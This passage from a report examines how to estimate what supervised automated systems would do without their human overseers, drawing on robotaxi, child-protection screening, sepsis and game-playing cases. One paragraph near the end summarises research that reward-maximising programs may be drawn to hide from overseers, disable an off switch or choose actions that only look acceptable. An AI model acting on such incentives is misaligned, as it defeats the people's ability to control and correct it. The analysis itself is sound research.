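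Researchers could use the interventions and the recordings around them to estimate what would have happened without the monitor, as Waymo did by simulation. Tesla would need to publish every remote-operator session, including those that ended well, with its length, the reason for it and who was driving. Federal rules don't provide this information. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) complained of "dangerous gaps" in the agency's data on automated vehicles, citing the Reuters investigation.

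A trial would give a more direct answer. Tesla could put monitors back into a random half of its driverless cars and run both halves with the same software, on the same streets and at the same hours. Remote operators would have to follow the same rules for both groups, and preferably would not know which cars had a monitor. If monitored cars had 12 crashes per million miles and cars without monitors had twice as many, about 2 million miles in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The fleet drove roughly half a million driverless miles in the third week of October, so the trial could have finished within two months. However, it would mostly measure minor contacts. Tesla would need about 18 million miles in each group to detect a doubling of airbag crashes from the human rate.

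Tesla can't run such a trial of FSD in owners' cars, because it can't leave half of them without a driver. It could instead publish a random sample of takeovers, let outside researchers judge which prevented a collision, and use the result to estimate c.

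## Child-protection screening with and without the workers' judgement

A child-protection worker who overrules a computer's score may leave a child in danger or send investigators to a family that didn't need them. Researchers therefore can't assume that overrides are harmless, whereas the formula for FSD's standalone record assumed that an owner who takes over never causes a crash. They have to find out whether overrides help at all, and they have had two unusual opportunities to do so: a randomised trial and a software fault that showed some workers the wrong scores.

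American child-protection agencies receive about four million calls a year reporting suspected child abuse or neglect. For each report, hotline workers decide, often within minutes, whether to send an investigator (*screen in*) or not (*screen out*). They can't investigate every family, and an investigation can be intrusive and frightening. Some agencies give workers a risk score from 1 to 20, which a program calculates from the family's records. A rule such as "investigate every report that scores 16 or more" would be a policy, and a worker who decides otherwise overrides it.

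### The Allegheny tool and its fault

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how it works. One model estimates the chance that the authorities will place a child outside the home, and another estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. Both use county records on everyone named in the report, including earlier child-welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioral health. The tool converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child on the report.

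If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries were wrongly returning zero, so the tool was calculating some scores from incorrect data. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues had both the score each worker saw and the score the tool should have shown, so they could check whether workers noticed the difference, which no agency could ethically have tested by experiment.

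### How workers responded to wrong scores

The researchers compared decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool, with those from August 2016 to December 2017. They left out reports for which workers had no choice, such as those alleging sexual abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate. The remaining 11,802 reports covered 27,575 child records.

Workers screened in about 45 per cent of cases in both periods, probably because the county investigates as many as its staff can handle. In the second period, though, they screened in 71 per cent of the cases whose correct score fell in the mandatory range, up from 58 per cent, and a smaller share of low-scoring cases.

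| Cases after the launch | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Score shown was 11–15, correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score shown was 11–15, correct score was the same or lower | About 30% |
| Tool showed the mandatory label | 66% |
| Tool showed the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |

If workers had followed the tool, the first two rates would be the same. Workers were especially good at spotting scores that were too low. When the correct score was in the mandatory range, they were about as likely to screen the case in whatever score they saw. This held even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, and an automatic cut-off would have missed those children.

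The workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high, and did so clearly only in the top range. They needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the tool there, but still screened out 34 per cent of all the cases it labeled mandatory and 43 per cent of those it labeled mandatory by mistake. They therefore followed most of the mistaken labels.

The investigators' findings support the workers' judgement. Among the cases that workers screened in with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county later provided services in more than half of those where that score was too low, and in 15 per cent of the others. Nobody knows what investigators would have found in the cases that workers screened out.

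This is good evidence that people can catch a data error, but it doesn't show that they improve on a tool that works properly. Workers could look up the correct history in the county's records, so they were partly repairing a fault that an engineer could also have repaired. The researchers also calculated the correct scores later, from records that may have changed by then. If an investigation added information that raised a child's score, it would look as though the worker had spotted an underestimate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes had less effect than the faulty queries.

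The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of hotline screening, found that less experienced workers follow the scores more closely than senior workers who had made decisions without them. As senior staff leave, the county may lose some of its ability to catch errors, even if the tool stays the same.

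### Racial gaps under the tool and under the workers

Workers' overrides also affect which families the county investigates. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with a rule that screens in every child the tool rates as high-risk. The county then told the researchers that its own analysis used different data and exclusions, so they repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the corrected figures.

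| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The tool-alone rule would screen in 58 per cent of all children, considerably more than the workers did, which could explain part of the difference. But a stricter rule that screened in only the mandatory group, 26 per cent of children, would still produce a gap of 11.7 points. Investigating fewer families therefore does not fully explain the workers' smaller gap.

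GroupLens' 2022 blog post on the study gives an example of workers departing from the score. One worker checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant, although the tool uses criminal history in its calculation.

Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the tool reduced the differences between Black and white children in screening and in removals from home. This is compatible with the figures above, because Rittenhouse compares workers who have the tool with workers who don't. A tool can help workers make more equal decisions even if its scores alone would produce less equal ones.

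A smaller gap isn't necessarily better for children, since it could mean that workers missed some who were in danger. Stapleton and colleagues tried to check this by measuring accuracy against the outcomes the tool predicts, but the result depended on the data. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children and the workers for 46.5 per cent. In the corrected analysis, the figures were 48.4 per cent and 50.4 per cent. The researchers no longer claim that either is more accurate.

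When a worker screens a child in, out-of-home placement becomes more likely, and placement is one of the predicted outcomes. Even perfect data would not remove this problem, which resembles that of the self-fulfilling medical forecasts.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Better Together* by using hospital records, which the agency doesn't control. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large Colorado county and included 4,681 children. A team of about five workers discussed each report. The team could see a score from a tool similar to Allegheny's only for a randomly chosen group of families.

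The Colorado tool predicts how likely the agency is to remove a child from home within two years. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.5 per cent, 15 means 14 per cent and 20 means 48 per cent. The tool relies mainly on the family's history with the agency and doesn't use the new allegation, which only the workers know about. The workers could ignore the score or not look at it. They recorded it in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

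Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a fall of 0.034 per child from an average of 0.166. Allowing for chance, the result is compatible with anything from a 43 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise. The main measure was a harm index that combines six kinds of hospital visit often linked to maltreatment, such as injuries and exposure to drugs. It fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant at the 5 per cent level. The share of children with extremely high harm fell from 1.5 to about 0.6 per cent, although Grimon and Mills had not planned that analysis.

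Workers achieved this without investigating more families, or more of the high-scoring ones. They screened in about 30 per cent of children in each group, and a child's score had almost no bearing on the decision. But they chose better with the tool, as the children they screened out came to less harm afterwards and investigators found injuries on more of the children they screened in. The notes suggest that the score led teams to talk more about how a family's situation had changed. Workers used the tool to direct their attention and rarely treated it as an instruction.

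Like a trial of FSD with an owner in every car, this trial can't show how well the tool would work alone. That would have required a third group in which the decision to investigate was based only on the score. Grimon and Mills could not include one, partly for legal reasons. Colorado must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score, and it can't investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation would not count as abuse or neglect.

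### Estimating decisions by the algorithm alone

Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have done. They took the group of children whose scores the tool had calculated but not displayed, ranked them by score, and assumed that the algorithm would screen in the top 30 per cent. They then compared this with the workers' decisions.

| Workers | Algorithm | Harm used in the estimate |
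|---|---|---|
| Screen in | Screen in | As observed |
| Screen out | Screen out | As observed |
| Screen in | Screen out | As observed |
| Screen out | Screen in | max(y − R, H) |

In the last row, y is the child's observed harm, R is how much an investigation reduces harm, and H is the lowest possible value of the index, which is the value for a child with no relevant hospital visits. Nobody knows R, so the researchers tried a range of values.

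The third row favors the algorithm by assuming that the children the workers investigated would have been no worse off without the investigation. The fourth row assumes that investigations do help the children the algorithm would have added. Together, these assumptions produce a best case for the algorithm, which can never look worse than the workers without scores.

Even so, workers who had the tool did slightly better than the algorithm's best case for any R below one standard deviation, and about equally well for larger values. One standard deviation would be a very large effect, since the children whom the agency removed from home differed from the others by only about half as much. However, the workers' advantage was not statistically significant.

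The floor H limits how much a large R helps the algorithm. At least 57 per cent of the children in the trial had no hospital visit after the report, so in this calculation an investigation could not improve their score.

Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the tool would outperform automation. They didn't measure a clear difference in harm, so for that outcome the conclusion depends on how generous their best-case bound for automation is. If the workers' investigations protected any of the children in the third row, automation would have done worse than the bound. But the bound also assumes that investigations never harm a child's health. If some do, automation could do better than the bound by cancelling them.

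The comparison also applies only to an algorithm that does not use the new allegation. The county deliberately left that information to the workers, which gave them an advantage. An algorithm that used it might do better. As a limiting case, Grimon and Mills considered a rule based on advance knowledge of which children would come to most harm. This rule did better than workers using the tool if an investigation reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation.

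Their other method for judging the workers' independence considers a smaller change, in which the agency must investigate every child above a certain score. The researchers measured harm among high-scoring children whom the workers had screened out. Without the tool, screened-out children with a score of 20 had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a mandatory rule might have protected some of them. When workers could see the score, the index was only about 0.1 above average. The workers had already picked out many of the children in danger, so a rule would have achieved less. The fall is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.07.

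The effect on equity is easier to estimate because it doesn't depend on R. The scores alone determine whom the algorithm would have screened in. At the same overall rate of 30 per cent, it would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than workers without the tool did. The gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were smallest when workers decided with the tool, but some of these estimates are imprecise, especially those for race, because only 170 children in the trial were Black.

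### Overrides that make results worse

Both child-protection studies favor the workers, but most research on human oversight is less encouraging. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them. In most studies, people were poor at judging when an algorithm was wrong, rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice.

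In several American jurisdictions, judges see a risk score with a recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. They often overrule recommendations to release, so more people wait for trial in jail. Several studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Overrides in those courts widened the racial gap, whereas child-protection workers' overrides in Allegheny County narrowed it.

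Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so it is hard to tell how many of these detentions were mistakes. This also makes a harmful overseer hard to detect. If a judge jails someone who would have committed no crime, the record shows no crime, just as it would if the judge had prevented one.

Green acknowledges that Allegheny's workers caught many errors, but objects to assuming that overseers generally will. The county has cited workers' discretion as a reason to expect "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" from the tool. Such assurances can make a bad algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors onto junior staff. Green wants agencies to provide evidence that their form of oversight works and to get public approval before they adopt an algorithm.

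Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied merchants at a car-parts retailer who could overrule a data-driven tool. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, the merchants did so 71 per cent of the time. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.8 per cent. The losses came from mature and declining products. For products whose sales were still growing, the overrides increased profits, perhaps because the tool had little sales history to learn from and the merchants knew more. The experiment measured profit rather than safety, but it shows that the same people using the same tool can help in some cases and do harm in others.

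Overrides can also do harm when neither the person nor the algorithm is wrong. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model a person who follows the algorithm with probability θ at each step and otherwise keeps to her usual practice. They prove that the mixture can be better than both policies or worse than both. Suppose a patient needs two doses of the same drug, and either of two drugs will work. The algorithm always recommends one drug and the doctor always prefers the other. Either policy alone would cure every patient, but if the doctor follows the algorithm with probability 0.9, independently for each dose, 18 per cent of patients get one dose of each drug and are not cured. If the cure instead required one dose of each drug, neither policy alone would cure anyone, but the same mixture would cure 18 per cent of patients.

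Reviews of experiments suggest that combining people with algorithms often worsens performance. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that measured people alone, algorithms alone and people with algorithms. The combination did best in only 16. A later meta-analysis found that, on average, combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, especially in decision-making tasks.

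### Measuring whether the overseer helps

McLaughlin and Spiess divide the result of a supervised system into two parts:

average outcome with the overseer = average outcome if everyone followed the recommendations + average change due to deviations from them

The first part is the algorithm's standalone performance, and the second is the overseer's contribution, which may be positive or negative. If it is negative, the algorithm would perform better alone than the supervised record shows.

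The number of overrides doesn't show whether overseers improve decisions or make them worse. In Colorado, workers screened in 30 per cent of children with almost no regard to the score, so they and the algorithm would have disagreed about roughly 42 per cent of children. The evidence suggests that the workers still probably did at least as well as the algorithm. The merchants also disagreed with their tool often, but they lost money. Overseers don't always improve decisions even when they have information the algorithm lacks. Judges see and hear the defendant, and may still make worse decisions than they would by following the score. An agency therefore has to measure the effect of its overseers in its own setting before it treats its supervised record as better or worse than the algorithm's own.

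Only cases in which the workers and the algorithm disagree can provide that measurement. Where the law allows, an agency could investigate a random half of the children whom its workers screened out but the algorithm ranked in the top 30 per cent. The difference in later harm between the two halves would replace the assumed value of R with a measured one. In a county like the one in Colorado, about 21 per cent of reported children would fall into this group. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the trial would need about 3,100 of them, drawn from some 15,000 reported children. That is three times the size of the Colorado trial, and the number would rise further after allowing for siblings, whose outcomes tend to be alike.

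The opposite experiment would withhold investigations from children a worker believed to be in danger, which few agencies could justify. Researchers will probably have to keep relying on bounds for those children.

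## What the cases share and where they differ

In all six cases people's help affected the outcomes, and someone then had to work out how the system would do without it.

| Case | Who intervened | What they knew that the log lacks | Actions recorded | Method for estimating performance without them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | A human, then a classifier trained on her decisions | Little; person and program saw the same screen | Proposed action, with overrides marked | Counting catastrophic proposals after training | One in 83 Pong games while still learning; none for a frozen copy that took its top-rated action |
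| Pneumonia | Hospital staff | How ill the patient looked, and what care followed | No treatments in the first data set | Assuming that low-risk patients would fare as well at home | No figure for asthmatic patients at home |
| Sepsis | Doctors and nurses | The patient's appearance, conversations, unrecorded illnesses | Four-hour summaries of two drug doses | Reweighting the records | Program far ahead of the doctors, probably on the strength of a few patients |
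| Waymo | Operator in the driver's seat | What she expected other people to do | Software's behavior and the operator's takeover | Simulating the seconds after each takeover | 46 contacts instead of 19 in 6.1 million miles |
| Tesla | Owners, monitors, remote operators | Unknown to outsiders | Tesla publishes crashes and miles, but no list of takeovers | Comparing crash rates before and after monitors left | Inconclusive |
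| Child protection | Screening workers | The new allegation (Colorado); the correct family history (Allegheny) | The tool's score and the workers' decision | Best-case bound for the tool alone | Workers with the tool slightly ahead, but not significantly |

The games were the only cases in which researchers could remove the overseer and let the harm happen. In the other cases, the result depends on an assumption, a reweighted log, a simulation or a bound. Waymo's estimate is the best supported of these, because its researchers had the recordings and the software and needed to fill in only a few seconds. The sepsis estimate is the weakest, and the only one in which the policy does much better than the people.

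### Help beyond the policy's actions or information

A safety driver who brakes uses a pedal that the software can also use, so engineers can teach the software to make the same correction. The software could possibly learn many of the corrections Tesla owners make, too. In Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, nine former data labelers and a former engineer described software that struggled to avoid emergency vehicles and to stop for school buses, both of which a car can do without a person.

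The pneumonia model was meant only to help choose between home and hospital, so it could not recommend intensive care. If close monitoring kept asthmatic patients alive, those sent home would have lost it, whatever their risk score. This limit came partly from the designers, since a model that could also recommend intensive care might have learned to send these patients there. Timing limited the AI Clinician in a similar way, because it chose doses only once every four hours and could not copy a nurse's brief adjustments.

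A policy that can take the action still needs information that indicates when to take it. Waymo's sensors recorded the drivers who tried to pass on the right as the test car turned, so its engineers could use the recordings to work on that weakness. The Colorado tool did not use the new allegation, and more cases of the same kind would not have supplied what the caller said.

The workers in Colorado may also have been trying to do something other than predict removal from home, which is what the tool does. An agency with few investigators wants to know where a visit will do the most good. Grimon and Mills report that the agency had investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might have added little. A worker who screened out such a child for that reason could be departing from the ranking without knowing anything that the county's records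 lacked. An analyst would then be wrong to attribute the decision to hidden information.

### Changes to the overseer and to the policy

Waymo and Tesla both took human overseers out of the car but kept remote staff. Tesla's remote staff can drive the cars, which Engadget describes as unusual among such services. Remote staff can rarely react to a sudden danger in time. A company that plans to move its overseers out of the car could therefore sort the logged interventions by how long each danger took to develop, and assume that remote staff could still make only the ones that were not urgent.

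The policy may change as well. If it stays the same, the company has to find out how its proposals turn out when nobody can stop them. If engineers train a new policy on the record, it may favor actions that ended well only because the overseer stepped in, as in the worked example. But retraining can make a system safer if the overrides serve as warnings, as they did at Waymo.

Langlois and Everitt describe a further risk for programs that learn to maximize total reward under supervision. Such a program may have an *adversarial state incentive* to reach situations where the overseer has less control, for example by hiding from her or disabling an off switch. It may also have an *adversarial policy incentive* to choose actions that look acceptable to her. Q-learning on executed actions has neither incentive, but it also doesn't account for an overseer who will stay. A company that keeps its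 overseer therefore faces a trade-off, because the objective that best fits the supervised system also rewards evading supervision.

### Recording the override and the reason for it

A log of the proposed action, the executed action and the time of the switch would be useful in nearly every case. The pneumonia records are the exception, because no program proposed actions and the records left out the treatment.

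The reason for an override matters most when the person acted on something the sensors missed. If a driver writes that a cyclist was looking at a phone, the engineers learn that the software lacks an input. If she writes instead that a passenger felt sick, they learn that the override probably didn't prevent a collision.

Written reasons are an imperfect source, however. The Colorado teams' notes on their discussions varied considerably in detail and quality. Grimon and Mills trained a model to predict from the topics in these notes whether a team had been able to see the risk score. Given one team with the score and one without, it would pick the right one about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The score had improved the teams' decisions but had little visible effect on their notes. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*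 adds that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or impossible. Even a complete and honest reason explains only why someone intervened, and the analyst still has to find out what would have happened without the intervention.

### Simulation and override counts

Simulation can supply the missing outcome when a danger develops within seconds. It needs good recordings and a tested model of how other people react, as in Waymo's case, and it can't show what the sensors missed or what happens later. Simulating a septic patient over three days, or a family over two years, would depend far more on the model and less on the recording.

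Waymo's figures show that counting overrides without simulating their outcomes gives only a very loose upper bound on the harm operators prevented. In the simulation by Schwall and colleagues, operators prevented 27 contacts and made two others less severe. The override-rate bound, which counts every override as a prevented harm, is more than 29,000. That is over a thousand times the simulated figure, because more than 99.9 per cent of disengagements led to no simulated contact.

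In simulation, the cars' rate without an operator was 7.5 contacts per million miles. To show just by counting disengagements that the true rate was no higher, Waymo could have had at most 29 of them, or one every 210,000 miles, but it had at least one every 210 miles.

Counts are also a poor way to track progress. If dangerous disengagements doubled from 29 to 58 and the harmless ones stayed the same, the total would rise by 0.1 per cent, less than it normally varies by chance. A company could also lower its count by discouraging operators from taking over early, which would make its testing more dangerous.

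In Pong, by contrast, the forbidden move was the catastrophe, so the number of blocked proposals was close to the number of catastrophes the program would have caused on its own. A count of overrides is useful to the extent that someone knows what share were necessary. Reviewers can estimate that share from a random sample, but if only one override in a thousand was necessary, they need a sample of about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one necessary override.

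### Bounds on hidden influence

When people acted on unrecorded facts and nobody can simulate the outcome, an analyst can fall back on bounds. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) calculates them for sepsis, with patients selected as for the AI Clinician and the same number of dose combinations. Like Hess and colleagues, it limits how far the true odds of a treatment can differ from the recorded odds, here by a factor Λ (lambda). The method replaces the average outcome of each treatment with a more pessimistic figure:

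pessimistic value = α · (average outcome) + (1 − α) · (average of the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of outcomes)

The more often staff gave the treatment, the closer α is to 1. If they gave it half the time and Λ is 2, α is 3/4 and the worst third of outcomes gets the remaining quarter of the weight. If four in five treated patients survive, scored +1, and one in five die, scored −1, the average is 0.6 and the pessimistic value is 0.4. The calculation repeats at each of up to 11 steps, so the pessimism accumulates.

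On the real records, ordinary offline learning produced a policy with a strongly positive expected value for most patients. At Λ = 2, the same policy's worst-case average was slightly negative, so it could do more harm than good. A policy trained for the worst case still averaged above zero at Λ = 2, but at Λ = 3 the values were mostly negative even for policies trained this way. These results show that a fairly modest hidden influence would be enough to reverse the favorable result, though they don't prove that such policies are harmful.

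*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a sepsis study that set Λ between 1.4 and 2.5, so a value of 2 is plausible. The bounds of Namkoong and colleagues tolerated a Γ above 5 for one confounded decision, but the survey notes that they stop being informative near 1.5 when hidden factors affect every decision. The safety driver in the worked example had a Γ of 39. Bounds can therefore allow for a doctor's mild preference, but hardly for an overseer whose job is to spot danger and intervene every time.

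*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration* gives a simple model in which the possible error from hidden factors grows in proportion to the number of steps if the system settles down after a disturbance, but can grow exponentially if disturbances grow from step to step. Pace and colleagues consider such bounds wide and often poorly suited to sequences of decisions. Kausik and colleagues point out that many methods also assume hidden factors are "memoryless", meaning that they do not carry over from one decision to the next. This assumption can fail in practice, since a nurse's impression that a patient is getting worse may last all night.

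Child-protection screening is a better fit, because each report leads to one main decision. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) gives a method for choosing the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline, and *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) develops a more recent method with the same aim. An agency could use such a method to show that a new rule beats the old one for any hidden influence up to a stated limit, but it would still have to set that limit by judgement.

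### Taking supervision away in stages

A randomised trial removes the need to guess that limit. Kallus and Zhou cite hormone replacement therapy, which researchers examined in an observational study and a clinical trial run in parallel. In the observational study, coronary heart disease was 40 to 50 per cent less common among women who took the therapy. In the trial, it was so much more common among women given the therapy that the researchers stopped the treatment early, and prescriptions later fell by 80 per cent.

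A company can test its overseers in the same way by assigning them at random to some cars or patients and not others. If removing all supervision at once is too dangerous, it can remove one layer at a time, for instance by moving the monitor from the car to a following vehicle and later leaving only remote staff. Each stage compares two levels of supervision, so the company has no direct evidence of how the policy performs alone until it removes the last layer.

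Tesla withdrew its monitors in roughly these steps, but it did not choose the cars at random and began with very few. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* reports, citing a tracking site, that at most eight cars in a fleet of 37 were running unsupervised in Austin after nearly a year of service. If eight cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 24,000 miles in a month. They would have about 0.4 crashes over that distance at the monitored cars' crash rate and about 0.8 at twice that rate, so a month without a crash would be unremarkable in either case.

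Old logs can make such a trial shorter if researchers use them cautiously. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration* uses its bounds to guide a program that then learns by trying actions itself. If the program uses the confounded log without accounting for the confounding, it can do worse than it would with no log.

In medicine, some stages may never be acceptable. Cooper and colleagues thought it unethical to send pneumonia patients home at random. That objection is weaker for patients whom both the model and the doctor consider safe at home. But a trial limited to them would probably exclude asthmatic patients, whose risk at home is the open question.

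### Keeping the same overseer

If the human overseer will stay in place, data recorded under supervision is the right data to use. The Colorado trial directly supports having workers use the tool, because it measured the two together. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complex cases. When the notes expressed uncertainty, as they did in about half of cases, access to the score lowered the harm index by about 0.1 standard deviations. It made no difference in the other cases. The trial did not test automating the simpler cases, because workers decided those in both groups.

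As in the worked example, the record applies only if the workload and the kinds of proposals stay much the same. It can't show how one remote operator would cope with twice as many cars, or whether a driver would stay alert if the software made a tenth as many mistakes.

### Baselines that were safe only with help

Safe policy improvement methods start from a baseline that people trust because of its record. If a human overseer helped produce that record, engineers have two sound ways to use such a method. They can define the baseline as the software and the overseer together, and claim an improvement only for a new policy with the same overseer, or they can test the software alone and use that result as the baseline.

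The second way is honest but sets a low standard. In the worked example, the baseline would go from 5 harms per 10,000 trips to 100. A new policy that caused 90 harms would then count as an improvement, although that is 18 times as many as the public experienced with the driver in the car. A company that wants to remove the driver without making the roads more dangerous has to compare the new policy alone with the old software and driver together:

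V_alone(new) ≥ V_supervised(baseline) − ζ

The log provides the right-hand side, but the left-hand side has to come from a simulation, a bound, a trial, or actions executed in fully recorded situations.

The choice of baseline also affects what the algorithm learns. Kallus and Zhou note that their method selects a different policy when the baseline changes. Other methods, like that of Laroche and colleagues, copy the baseline where there is little data. If the baseline includes the driver, such a method has to copy what she did in those situations or hand control back to a person.
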